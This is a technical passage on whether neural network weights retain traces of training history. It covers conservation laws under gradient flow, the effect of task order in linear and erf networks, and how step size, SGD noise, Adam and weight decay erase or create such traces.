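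dE₁/dτ = −(1/N)·(E₃·Jᵀ + J·E₃ᵀ)

dE₂/dτ = (1/N)·(E₃ᵀ·J + Jᵀ·E₃)

dE₃/dτ = −(1/N)·(E₁·J − J·E₂)

All three errors start at zero. Their rates of change contain only the errors multiplied by slopes, so the errors stay zero whatever the tasks and their order. P and W are tables of inner products, so they cannot have negative eigenvalues, and the positive square root is the right one.

The earlier count missed this because it treated the four eigenvalues of K as four separate conditions. For this start, two of them equal N and the other two equal −N. Coinciding eigenvalues restrict the overlaps more than four separate conditions would, much as the single equation x² + y² = 0 fixes both x and y. The ten overlaps can then vary in only four dimensions, and the visible overlaps account for all four.

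The task doesn't determine zu and vm individually, but here the starting point also determines their sizes. Because uu − vv and zz + vv − mm − uu both stay at zero, P and W have the same diagonal entries. They also have the same eigenvalues, so their off-diagonal entries can differ only in sign. Comparing the top-left entries of P² and W² then gives zu² = vm². Task A requires the product of these two overlaps to be 0.8, so both end at √0.8 or both end at −√0.8.

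With the positive root, the formulas predict these values in the A–B–A experiment:

| Overlaps | Start | After A | After B | After A again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zz and mm | 1 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| vv and uu | 1 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| zv and mu | 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

A real network of 500 units only approximates this start, because its cross-overlaps begin at around 0.04 in size rather than at zero. (They can't all be zero, because if zu, vm, mu and zv were, the filter task would give zu and vm no gradient.) A small trace therefore remains possible in principle. The experiment is also a fairly mild test, since A and B are similar filters and the route back may nearly retrace the route out.

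### A linear network that does keep a trace

Weight vectors that start with unequal lengths can leave a trace even in a linear network under exact gradient flow. One example is a two-layer network with output y = (z·m)x₁ + (z·u)x₂, where m holds the weights from the first input to the hidden units, u holds the weights from the second input, and z holds the weights from the hidden units to the output. The output depends on the dot products z·m and z·u, but not on the other four, z·z, m·m, u·u and m·u.

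Let the three vectors start at right angles, with zz = mm = 1 and uu = 4. One twin trains first on examples where x₂ is zero, then on examples where x₁ is zero. The other twin does the same in the opposite order. While x₂ is zero, u does not change, and gradient flow mixes the other two vectors:

z becomes z·cosh(r) + m·sinh(r)

m becomes m·cosh(r) + z·sinh(r)

where r grows with the amount of training. The other phase mixes z and u in the same way.

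Suppose both twins end at y = x₁ + x₂. Their first phases have to aim slightly low, at slopes of about 0.98 and 0.92, because the second phase also raises the slope that the network learned first. A final common task that asks for y = x₁ + x₂ would leave both twins where they are, since their error is already zero. The formulas give these final values of mu:

| Starting lengths | mu if x₁ came first | mu if x₂ came first |
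|---|---|---|
| mm = 1, uu = 4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| mm = 1, uu = 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the two networks have the same function but different histories, and an invisible overlap shows which network has which history. The difference also affects later learning. If both networks are now trained on a new slope for x₁ alone, zu changes at the rate −(1/N)·mu·g(zm). The same error on x₁ initially disturbs the slope for x₂ more than twice as much in the second network as in the first.

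In the second row, all the overlaps agree, but the individual weights differ. If x₁ came first, the final m is a mixture of the starting m and the starting z. If x₂ came first, the final m also contains some of the starting u, which z picked up before m was updated from z. Anyone who has kept the starting weights can therefore tell the two histories apart, although the networks behave the same and their overlaps will respond in the same way to any later task. So the return of the overlaps in Ger and Barak's experiment does not show that every weight returned.

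### When the order of gradients does not matter

The difference between the two orders is easiest to see for single steps. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* compares one gradient step on task A followed by one on task B with the same two steps in reverse. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) gives the difference in the final weights, for a small step size η, as

η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B)

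where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses, and H_A and H_B are their matrices of second derivatives. The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket. It measures how much a step on one task changes the gradient of the other, with the two directions of influence subtracted. On every model in the study, the measured difference was between 0.99 and 1.00 times the predicted one for η up to 0.01. The formula covers only one small step on each task, but *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses the same bracket to choose the order of data sets when training a model further.

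In the two-input network, the bracket between zm and zu rotates the vectors m and u within the plane they span. A small rotation of this kind changes mu in proportion to uu − mm. The starting lengths mattered in the example because the rotation leaves the overlaps unchanged if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

If every such bracket is zero, the order of gradients has no effect even on the individual weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, study networks whose weights affect the loss only through a set of quantities w. They call the parametrization commuting if the bracket is zero for every pair of these quantities. The current weights then depend only on the starting weights and the sum of all gradients with respect to w so far, even if the loss switches from one task to another partway through.

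Li and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, w determines that sum. If two networks start from the same weights and end with the same w, their final weights must therefore be identical, so a commuting parametrization rules out a trace in the weights. The simplest way to make a parametrization commute is to give each quantity its own weights, as in wᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². In the recurrent network, zm and vu commute because they share no vector, and so do zu and vm. But zm and zu share z and do not commute. Li and colleagues show that the same problem arises in matrix factorization, where the quantities are the entries of a product of two weight matrices.

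Even a commuting parametrization can retain a trace of earlier training if the final task does not determine w. For example, suppose a network computes y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, with w₁ and w₂ themselves as its weights, and in the final task x₁ always equals x₂ and w₁ and w₂ must add up to 1. Gradient flow changes both weights by the same amount, so a network that starts this task with weights (2, 0) ends at (1.5, −0.5), and one that starts with (0, 2) ends at (−0.5, 1.5). The two networks agree on every input in the final task but disagree whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

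### Wide linear networks and ReLU networks

Marcotte and colleagues (2025) ask when a network's starting weights and present function determine how the function will respond to a gradient. When they do, earlier training can affect later learning only through the function itself. For a two-layer linear network with r hidden units, let U hold the weights out of the hidden units and V the weights into them, so that the network computes U·Vᵀ. The difference UᵀU − VᵀV stays constant during training. They call a start relaxed balanced if this difference is a multiple of the identity matrix. They prove that, after such a start, the starting weights and present function do determine the response if U and V have full rank and r is no larger than the number of inputs or the number of outputs.

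They also prove a converse, assuming that U and V have full rank and r is at most the larger of the two numbers. If the start is not relaxed balanced and the loss may change along the way, no formula based on the start and the present product U·Vᵀ gives the right response along every route. Their proof joins several stretches of gradient flow, each with its own loss, to reach every nearby weight setting that the conservation laws allow. Training on a sequence of tasks joins stretches of gradient flow in much the same way.

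The converse does not cover the recurrent network, which corresponds to two inputs, two outputs and r = N. Marcotte and colleagues list such wide networks as an open case. The calculations above show that both outcomes occur in wide networks, so a general rule would have to distinguish them. Although the large standard-normal start is not relaxed balanced, its visible overlaps determine all the others. In the two-input network with uu = 4, which is also wide, learning depends on the route.

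ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, have fewer conservation laws. In a two-layer network without biases, each hidden unit conserves the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. Marcotte and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that this is the full list for two layers, under a condition on the loss.

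Even so, the later paper shows that near any setting with no zero weights, the values these laws conserve are enough to determine every weight from the path-lifting, which lists the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. Within such a neighbourhood, two ReLU networks with the same initial weights and the same path-lifting therefore have the same final weights, so no trace is possible.

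In practice, this rules out much less than it seems to, because networks with the same outputs can have different path-liftings. If two hidden units respond to the same training inputs, only their combined contribution affects the loss, and earlier training may have changed how much of it comes from each unit. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 794,000 weights, excluding biases, and these laws remove only 1,000 dimensions. A trace in the other 793,000 would show up as a difference in the path-lifting.

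The loss function can add conservation laws. One example is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which the condition in the 2023 proof excludes. Its slopes with respect to the class scores always add up to zero, so under gradient flow the sum of the weights from each hidden unit to all the classes stays constant. Attention layers, which combine information from different words in a language model, also have conservation laws. If Q and K now stand for a layer's query and key matrices, which determine how strongly the words influence one another, gradient flow conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ. An experimenter can compute such quantities before and after each phase of training. If they drift, as they may with finite steps, noise, weight decay or the Adam optimizer, an argument that relies on their staying constant no longer rules out a trace.

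## Follow a trace forming in a nonlinear network

The linear recurrent network conserves the matrix K because each slope of its loss changes the pair z and v in step with the pair m and u. In the erf network, the loss also depends on mm, mu and uu. The slopes with respect to these three overlaps move m and u but leave z and v alone, so nothing cancels their effect. For units i and j,

dKᵢⱼ/dτ = (2/N)·[2·g(mm)·mᵢ·mⱼ + g(mu)·(mᵢ·uⱼ + uᵢ·mⱼ) + 2·g(uu)·uᵢ·uⱼ]

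Ger and Barak conclude that the broken law makes a trace in the invisible overlaps possible. Without the constraint, two networks with different histories can end up with different overlaps, but they don't have to.

How many of the linear network's conservation laws still hold depends on the nonlinearity. Each ReLU unit has one, because multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. This isn't true of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) proves that a feedforward network with a layer of GELU units has no conservation laws except constants.

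### A network described by three numbers

Deleting u and v from Ger and Barak's equations leaves a network without recurrent connections, which is simple enough to follow by hand. They do not study this case, but its equations follow directly from theirs. Three overlaps remain. From here on, p stands for zm, q for mm and r for zz (so p and q no longer stand for the coordinates of the activity). For a constant input x, the activity settles at x·m, and the output is

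y = p·x/√(1 + πqx²/2)

For small inputs the output is close to p·x, and for large inputs it levels off at ±p·√(2/(πq)). So p sets the slope for small inputs, and q sets how soon the units saturate. The output does not depend on r.

Let g_p and g_q be the slopes of the loss with respect to p and q, and let a prime mean the rate of change in training, with the factor 1/N absorbed into the unit of time. Then

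p′ = −(q + r)·g_p − 2p·g_q

q′ = −2p·g_p − 4q·g_q

r′ = −2p·g_p

A loss on p adds a multiple of z to m and a multiple of m to z, with signs that depend on whether p has to rise or fall. A loss on q only lengthens or shortens m. The change in m's length also changes p, because p is the overlap of m with z, but it doesn't change z, and so doesn't change r.

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives r′ − q′ = 4q·g_q. Adding this up from the start of training to its end at time T gives

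r(T) − r(0) = q(T) − q(0) + 4∫q·g_q dτ

The integral records the training history by adding up how strongly training has pushed on q directly, rather than changing it as a side effect of changing p. If two networks start the same and end with the same q, their final values of r differ by exactly four times the difference between their integrals. In a linear network, a loss on the output does not depend on q, so the integral is always zero and r − q never changes.

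### Two orders, one function

Suppose two copies start with p = 0 and q = r = 1. The first copy trains with a loss on p alone, then with a loss on q alone. The second uses the same losses in the opposite order.

While the loss acts on p alone, q − r and (q + r)² − 4p² stay constant. From this start, q = r = √(1 + p²), so q and r have both risen to 1.25 when p reaches 0.75. The loss on q then raises q from 1.25 to 5. Since q is the squared length of m, this doubles the length of m and so doubles p to 1.5, while r stays at 1.25.

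In the second copy, the loss on q comes first and takes q to 4.625, leaving p and r unchanged. The loss on p then takes p to 1.5. During this phase, q − r stays at 3.625 while q + r grows from 5.625 to 6.375, so q ends at 5 and r at 1.375.

| Stage | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both copies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First copy, after the loss on p | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First copy, after the loss on q | 1.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
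| Second copy, after the loss on q | 0 | 4.625 | 1 |
| Second copy, after the loss on p | 1.5 | 5 | 1.375 |

Both copies now have p = 1.5 and q = 5, so they give the same output for every input, but they differ in r. The difference is in the part of z perpendicular to m. Its squared length, r − p²/q, is 0.8 in the first copy and 0.925 in the second.

The history integral explains the gap. In both copies, q rose by 4. Direct pressure on q produced 3.75 of this rise in the first copy and 3.625 in the second. The rest came from training on p, which raises r as much as it raises q, so r rose by 0.25 in the first copy and 0.375 in the second.

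A final task that both copies already solve cannot remove the difference. If p = 1.5 and q = 5 minimise its loss, g_p and g_q are both zero, and all three rates of change are zero as well. However long the common training lasts, r stays at 1.25 in one copy and 1.375 in the other. (This is exact only in the limit of many units. In a finite network, the final task could still pull weakly on the weights that hold the trace.)

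The trace affects later learning, but only slightly here. The response of p to its own slope is proportional to q + r, which is 2% larger in the second copy. If both copies then train on p alone until it reaches 3, q ends at about 5.94 in the first and 5.92 in the second. The two functions were identical before this training and now differ slightly.

### The same comparison with losses on the output alone

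The second history doesn't isolate what the nonlinearity contributes. While p is zero, the output is zero for every input, whatever the value of q, so no loss on the output can change q. The first phase therefore needs a loss that depends on the hidden activity, such as one that pushes the mean squared activity, which is q·x², toward a target. But a loss of this kind would break the conservation law in a linear network too. To isolate the nonlinearity's contribution, both phases have to use losses on the output.

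Small and large inputs can serve as the two tasks. For very small inputs, the loss depends on p alone. For very large inputs, it depends on the level at which the output saturates, which is proportional to p/√q. With this second loss, the two terms in q′ cancel, so training on large inputs changes p and r but leaves q fixed.

Again, let two copies start with p = 0 and q = r = 1. One trains on small inputs until p is 1.12 and q is 1.5, then on large inputs until p is 1.5. The other trains on large inputs until p is 0.89, then on small inputs until p is 1.5, which brings q to 1.5 as well. Both now compute the same function, but r is about 1.98 in the first copy and 1.93 in the second. This is a smaller trace than before, but it needs nothing except ordinary training on outputs. (In a real network, very large inputs would probably strain the Gaussian assumption, because they change the input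 weights mainly of the few units where those weights are close to zero.)

In the linear version of the network, y = p·x, so small and large inputs both constrain only p. If training begins from the same start, q = r = √(1 + p²) throughout, whichever task comes first. Any copy that ends at p = 1.5 therefore has q = r = 1.80, and no trace can form in the overlaps.

### The route decides the trace

Eliminating the two slopes from the equations gives the change in r for any small change in p and q:

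dr = p·(2q·dp − p·dq)/(q·(q + r) − p²)

The loss no longer appears. Because p and q determine the network's function, r depends only on its own starting value and the route the function took, regardless of which tasks led the function along that route or how fast it moved. A linear network of this size can change only p, so its function has to retrace its route to return. In the nonlinear network, the function moves in a plane and can return by a different route.

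The network can also retrace its path. Suppose the first copy, at p = 0.75 and q = r = 1.25, is trained on q until q reaches 5, and then trained on q again until q is back at 1.25. All three overlaps and every individual weight return to their earlier values, because this training only lengthens m and then shortens it again. The detour changed the network's function considerably but left no trace in the weights. The A–B–A protocol could therefore miss a network's capacity to keep traces.

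Order matters in this network because mixing m with z and then lengthening m gives a different result from lengthening m first. Li and colleagues give a quick check for quantities that, like overlaps, are quadratic in the weights. Each quantity corresponds to a symmetric matrix, and the order of training does not affect the weights if all these matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result. The matrix for p swaps the two vectors, turning (m, z) into (z, m). The matrix for q turns (m, z) into (2m, 0). They do not commute, because applying the swap first gives (2z, 0) and applying it second gives (0, 2m).

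A theorem of Marcotte and colleagues shows that there is no conservation law among p, q and r. The number of laws equals the number of dimensions minus the number of directions in which the gradients can move the weights, including the new directions that come from their Lie brackets. The gradients of p and q supply two directions, and their bracket supplies a third unless p is zero or m and z are parallel. These three directions span the three-dimensional space of overlaps. A suitable sequence of losses can therefore raise or lower r and return p and q to their original values.

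This can happen even though the gradient never points along a direction that leaves the function unchanged. Similarly, a car's wheels do not let it slide sideways, but a driver can move it sideways by going forwards and backwards with the wheels turned. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, work out when such movement is possible. A function-preserving direction gives a conserved quantity only if the directions at neighbouring weight settings fit together as the gradient of a single function. In their example, a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has four independent function-preserving directions but only three conserved quantities, because rotating the hidden layer has no corresponding conserved quantity. A symmetry in a network is therefore not enough to show that training holds the corresponding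 weights in place.

A trace that some sequence of losses could produce may never arise in realistic training. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) formalizes this distinction by weighting each hidden direction by how much natural training histories vary along it. A direction that affects future learning still gets zero weight if no natural history moves a network along it.

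In the three-number network, at least, two copies that enter the final task from different points would end with the same r only by coincidence. Suppose the final task has a single best pair of values for p and q, and the loss rises in every direction away from it. The starting points that lead to a given final r then form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of overlaps, and the copies agree only if both start on the same surface. However, their surfaces may well be so close together that the trace would be too small to detect.

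### Which overlaps converge in the full network

Visible overlaps converge only as far as the final task determines them. In the three-number network, a final task with only small inputs determines p but not q. If the first copy starts this task right after its loss on p, and the second right after its loss on q, both can reach p = 1.5, but q ends at 1.80 in the first and at 5 in the second. The two copies then give the same outputs on the final task but different outputs on larger inputs. So a visible overlap can hold a trace whenever the final task uses too narrow a range of inputs to determine it.

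In the full rank-1 erf network, the freedom to rescale u and v means that even a task covering every possible input can fix four of the seven visible overlaps only in combination:

| Overlaps | What the final task can fix |
|---|---|
| mm, zm, vu | Each value |
| zu, vm, mu, uu | Only the combinations zu·vm, mu·vm and uu·vm² |
| zz, vv, zv | Nothing |

The same freedom also restores one conservation law from the linear network. For any loss on the output, uu − vv stays constant in the erf network too. Twin networks start with the same uu − vv, so the invisible overlap vv can differ between them only if uu differs by the same amount. If uu converges, so does vv, and among the invisible overlaps only zz and zv can still hold a trace.

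For zz, the history integral carries over from the small network. Combining the overlap equations with the law for uu − vv gives

zz(T) − zz(0) = mm(T) − mm(0) + (4/N)∫[mm·g(mm) + mu·g(mu) + uu·g(uu)] dτ

If the final task fixes mm, twins end with the same mm, and any difference in zz is the difference between their integrals. The three overlaps in the bracket affect the output only through Δ, the variance of activity across the units, so the bracket measures how the loss would respond if Δ grew by a small percentage. The integral therefore adds up how strongly training has pushed the units into or out of saturation.

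This suggests why Ger and Barak's two first tasks could leave different traces. Holding one of two values in memory requires saturation, but saturation distorts the input-proportional output needed to report the strength of noisy evidence. The two tasks therefore probably contribute different amounts to the integral, although the common task that follows also contributes and could reduce the difference.

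In the example run from Ger and Barak's twin experiment, all the overlaps differed between the twins after the first task. After the common task, the visible overlaps matched except for very small differences, which Ger and Barak attribute to incomplete convergence, while the invisible overlaps still differed. This fits their conjecture, but the law for uu − vv gives a sharper prediction that the twins' gap in vv should equal their gap in uu, which one can check in any such run. Any difference between the two gaps comes from the finite steps of the simulation, not from the tasks the twins learned.

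## Account for step size, noise, optimizer and weight decay

In the two-weight network y = a·b·x, gradient flow keeps D = a² − b² constant, so two copies that started at (2, 0.5) and learned different tasks came back to the same weights. Real training runs don't follow gradient flow exactly. They take steps of finite length, usually estimate the gradient from a random sample of the data, often use an optimizer such as Adam that rescales the steps, and may shrink all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). Each of these departures changes D. A departure can leave a trace of earlier training if its effect on D depends on the task, and it erases traces if it pulls every network towards the same value of D, though some departures do both.

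### Finite steps record past errors

One step of size η replaces a with a − η·g·b and b with b − η·g·a, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product a·b. In the new value of a² − b², the terms proportional to η cancel and the terms in η² remain:

D becomes (1 − η²g²)·D

With η = 0.1 and g = 2, the factor is 0.96. Since g grows with the error, D shrinks most when the network makes large errors, so the final value of D depends on the errors made during training.

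Suppose the loss is half the squared difference between a·b and its target, so that g is just that difference, and let η be 0.1. One copy learns to triple its input and the other to halve it, then both learn to return it unchanged:

| First task | D at the start | D after the first task | D after the return | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple the input | 3.75 | 3.55 | 3.38 | (1.91, 0.52) |
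| Halve the input | 3.75 | 3.74 | 3.72 | (1.99, 0.50) |

Both copies compute y = x again, but their weights now differ. Training corrected an error of 2 in each phase for the first copy and only 0.5 for the second. D is a crude record of earlier training because two quite different first tasks would leave the same D if their squared errors had the same effect. The record also depends on the step size. With steps a tenth as long, each step changes D about a hundredth as much and training needs ten times as many steps, so the gap in D between the copies falls from 0.34 to roughly 0.03.

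The same shrinkage erases information about the starting weights, because it brings different initial values of D closer together. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran 20 steps of gradient descent on the loss (ab − 1)² from the weights (1, 6), where D is −35. D stayed near −35 with a step size of η = 0.01, but ended near −3 with η = 0.04.

They also derive the corresponding change for linear networks of any depth. The change per step is again proportional to η², but it can go in either direction, depending on the current weights and gradient. The matrix K of the linear recurrent network changes in a similar way, so Ger and Barak needed small steps for it to stay constant in the A–B–A experiment.

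### Weight decay erases without recording the task

Weight decay with strength λ adds −λa to the rate of change of a and −λb to that of b. The gradient terms still cancel in D, and what remains is

D(t) = e^(−2λt)·D(0)

This formula does not depend on the task, so two copies that start from the same weights and train for equal times have the same D throughout, whatever they learn. If one trains for longer, its D will be smaller, but only because of the extra training time. Differences already produced by finite steps shrink at the same rate.

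Halving D from 3.75 moves the solution with product 1 from (2, 0.5) to about (1.52, 0.66). If weight decay continues, the weights approach a = b. (Their product ends slightly below 1, because the pull towards zero has to balance the pull of the task.)

In the linear recurrent network, weight decay shrinks every entry of K by the same factor, which removes the kind of trace that unequal starting lengths can leave. In the earlier two-input example, two networks both computed y = x₁ + x₂, but the invisible overlap mu was 0.18 in one and 0.39 in the other. As their conserved matrix approaches zero, the visible overlaps determine all the others, and mu approaches 0.71 in both networks if λ is small.

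Weight decay also works on the trace in the nonlinear three-number network, where p, q and r stood for the overlaps zm, mm and zz. There, r − q kept a running total of how strongly training had pushed on q. With weight decay, that total leaks:

r′ − q′ = 4q·g_q − 2λ·(r − q)

A push from t time units ago now counts with weight e^(−2λt). The two copies in that example had the same function, with p = 1.5 and q = 5, but differed in r. If the final task holds p and q at these values and λ is small, r falls towards p²/q = 0.45 in both copies. At that value z is parallel to m, so the perpendicular part of z, which carried the trace, is gone. A nonlinear network can therefore keep its trace indefinitely under gradient flow alone but lose it when weight decay is added.

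### Noise keeps moving the weights after the loss has settled

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Once a network has learned its task, the slope averaged over all examples is zero, but the slope on a single batch usually isn't. In the two-weight network, each batch still multiplies D by 1 − η²g², so D keeps shrinking. If η is 0.1 and the typical size of g is also 0.1, D halves about every 6,900 steps.

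This kind of noise can leave a trace of the first task, because D shrinks faster when that task's gradients have more scatter. During the common task, noise shrinks D in both copies. If D starts at 3.38 in one copy and 3.72 in the other, halving both values ten times reduces the gap from 0.34 to about 0.0003. If both copies receive the same slopes, the ratio between the two values stays the same, so perfectly precise measurements could still tell the copies apart. With any fixed amount of measurement error, the difference eventually becomes too small to detect. Noise that drives every network to the same balanced solution, D = 0, eventually removes the differences in D that it created.

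*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the effect of noise depends on its source. On a network like this one, SGD converges to the balanced solution, whereas random noise added directly to the weights makes them diffuse along the curve of solutions. The added noise does not change D on average, but it increases the spread of D over time, so it hides a trace in random variation without making the networks more alike.

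*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to a broad class of symmetries that leave the loss unchanged. Along such a symmetry, every weight setting has a unique attracting point, where the gradient noise in different parts of the network balances. Where that point lies can depend on the data, so noise in the first phase may push twins towards different points, while noise in the common phase pushes them towards the same one. The theorem does not cover differences that these symmetries cannot produce, and two networks may well retain those.

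Das and colleagues illustrate the basic effect with a two-weight network whose target changes each step, cycling through 0, 1 and 2. The best constant product of the weights is 1, but even there the loss has a nonzero slope on two of every three steps. From the same start at D = −35, runs with both step sizes brought D to about zero within 50,000 steps.

Ger and Barak observed a similar drift in their linear recurrent network. After the A–B–A phases, they continued training on task A from epoch 1000 with Gaussian noise added to the target outputs, and the entries of K began to drift. Invisible overlaps such as uu decreased, while vu barely changed. The solution with the smallest weights has zz = mm = 1 and uu = vv = 0.8, well below the values that gradient flow gives for task A, so the overlaps could decrease substantially.

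The visible overlaps zu and vm also drifted. The filter task fixes only their product, and Ger and Barak explain that noise drives them towards the balanced point, where they are equal. In an infinitely large network, gradient flow would already have balanced them, so the drift presumably removed an imbalance that the 500 units had by chance at the start. A difference in zu between two networks may therefore not last, even though zu is visible.

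Ger and Barak present label noise as a way to break the conservation law that keeps the linear network from storing its history. The noise does break the law, but the drift in this experiment is not a trace of task B, because a network trained only on task A would presumably have drifted in the same direction when the noise began.

### Adam changes D sooner, but may then stall

Because Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of its gradient's size, it in effect multiplies the step for a in the two-weight network by some factor α and the step for b by another factor β. Das and colleagues show that D then changes in one step by

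−2η·g·a·b·(α − β) + η²g²·(α²b² − β²a²)

Ordinary gradient descent has α = β = 1, so the first term vanishes. With Adam the factors usually differ, so D changes in proportion to η instead of η², and therefore much faster when steps are small.

Breaking the old conservation law does not by itself create a trace. Suppose Adam's averages always matched the current gradients. Each weight would then move by exactly η at every step, and positive weights a and b would rise and fall together, so a − b would stay constant. A copy that learned to triple its input would go from (2, 0.5) to about (2.64, 1.14), then return to (2, 0.5) when it learned the last task. A copy that first learned to halve its input would also return to (2, 0.5). In practice, the averages lag behind the gradients by an amount that depends on what the network has recently been learning, so the final weights can carry a trace of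 earlier training.

Ger and Barak repeated the A–B–A protocol with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. This time the invisible overlaps settled at new values after the return to task A. This is better evidence for history dependence than the label-noise phase provided, because the targets contained no noise that could have moved the weights. A control network that stayed on task A throughout would strengthen this evidence by ruling out an effect of the extra training alone.

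How long such a trace would last depends on whether the gradients vanish. When Das and colleagues used Adam with exact gradients on their two-weight problem, D moved from −35 to about −27 and stopped, because the gradient vanished once the product reached 1. When they used Adam with changing targets, the weights kept moving and D reached about zero within 200,000 steps.

### How long the starting weights matter in larger networks

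In the two-weight formulas, whether a trace survives depends on how long training lasts, and the trace might take far longer to disappear than any real training run. Das and colleagues measured how long one property of the starting weights continues to matter in image classifiers. They did not vary the first task, but their results give an idea of how quickly common training methods erase traces of earlier training.

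They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the random starting weights by one of 25 scales between 0.1 and 2.5, and combined each scale with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds. This gave 6,250 networks, each trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data). For each optimizer and batch size, they averaged the test accuracy at each scale and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. If the spread is small, the starting scale has stopped affecting accuracy.

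These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a constant hardly changes its output. But the starting scale of the weights affects how the unit learns. If the weights are 25 times larger, the gradient is 25 times smaller, so the relative change in the weights from one step of plain gradient descent is 625 times smaller.

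The starting scale still had a strong effect after training with plain SGD at a low learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. Average accuracy on the training images was at least 99.5% at every scale, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. With Adam, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points, even though the learning rate was the same and there was no weight decay. With batches of 16, the spread was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam.

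More training of the same kind made little difference. Extending SGD from 300 to 5,000 epochs with batches of 16 reduced the spread only from 22.8 to 21.9 points, in an experiment with one seed per scale. Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure. Since the noise in a batch gradient has a variance proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, they add up η²/b over all steps. Applying their formula to the runs without weight decay, and ignoring the gradual reduction of the learning rate in most of them, gives this order:

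| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Sum of η²/b | Spread in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The sum predicts the spread far better than the number of epochs does. The spread stays above 20 points until the sum approaches 1, then falls. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because some of these runs used a single seed and the networks in the last row reached only about 91% accuracy on their training images.

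A penalty on large weights, which acts like weight decay in SGD, had a stronger effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points under a penalty of 0.001 and 0.9 points under a penalty of 0.005. Das and colleagues roughly estimate that λt was 0.94 with the smaller penalty and 4.7 with the larger. By the formula e^(−2λt), about 15% of D would then remain with the smaller penalty and less than 0.01% with the larger. The formula comes from linear networks, so for a ResNet these percentages compare timescales but are not precise predictions.

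A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation gave 94.2% accuracy at both the smallest and the largest initialization scale. The regularization used to improve accuracy thus also removed the effect of initialization scale on accuracy. A trace of an earlier task may well be just as short-lived under such a recipe if it lies in a quantity that weight decay and noise control.

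However, the networks may still have differed internally, as Mutlu's equally accurate pairs did. Das and colleagues did not try to read the starting scale from the final weights of the standard recipe. (They did record the overall size of the weights in the main experiment. SGD left it dependent on the starting size, while Adam brought the networks towards a common size.)

The effects of other starting conditions seem to last longer in language models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on the same data and could still tell which model had generated a text. Even a different random seed could leave a recognizable difference. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces one such difference to the starting weights. A randomly initialized language model is already more likely to output some tokens (words or word pieces) than others,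 and which ones depends on the seed. The paper uses this bias as a fingerprint that remains detectable at any later point in training.

These findings are compatible with those of Das and colleagues, because the components of a starting condition can fade at different rates. Weight decay quickly removes an imbalance between layers, but it may not favour one set of token preferences over another. A trace of earlier training is likely to last longest where nothing in the later training pushes the networks toward a common value.

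### Optimizer state and data order carry history too

Some optimizer averages last much longer than ordinary momentum, which has a half-life of seven steps. Adam's average of squared gradients usually has β = 0.999, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give its half-life as 693 steps.

Suppose task A produced gradients ten times as large as task B's for some weight, and the common task produces gradients like task B's. Adam will at first move that weight about ten times more slowly in the network previously trained on A, because its running average of squared gradients still reflects task A. That influence fades after a few thousand steps, but the unequal steps will already have changed the weights, and that change may persist. Resetting both optimizers when the common task begins, as Mutlu did, prevents this.

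To measure how much the optimizer's memory matters, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose copying the complete state of a training run and changing one thing in one copy, for example by clearing the optimizer's averages. Both copies then train on the same batches, with the same random alterations, for one or two half-lives. The experimenter compares their outputs at that point and again at the end of training, and repeats the test with several seeds to estimate the uncertainty. Other stored quantities can also affect the comparison and need to be controlled. Batch normalization, for instance, keeps running averages of activity for use at test time, so two networks with identical weights can give different outputs.

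The order of the data also matters because swapping two batches generally changes the final weights. If the order is random and independent of the first task, it adds variation within each group of networks but does not help identify which task came first.

The order of batches in the common task can also depend on the first task. If training on task A draws more random numbers than training on task B, and the program never resets its random number generator, the twins start the common task with the generator in different states and receive different batches. Restarting the generator from the same seed fixes this. Some programs also select difficult examples more often, and which examples are difficult may depend on what the network learned earlier. In that case, the experimenter has to record one sequence of batches and use it for both twins.

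## Train twin networks and decode which task came first

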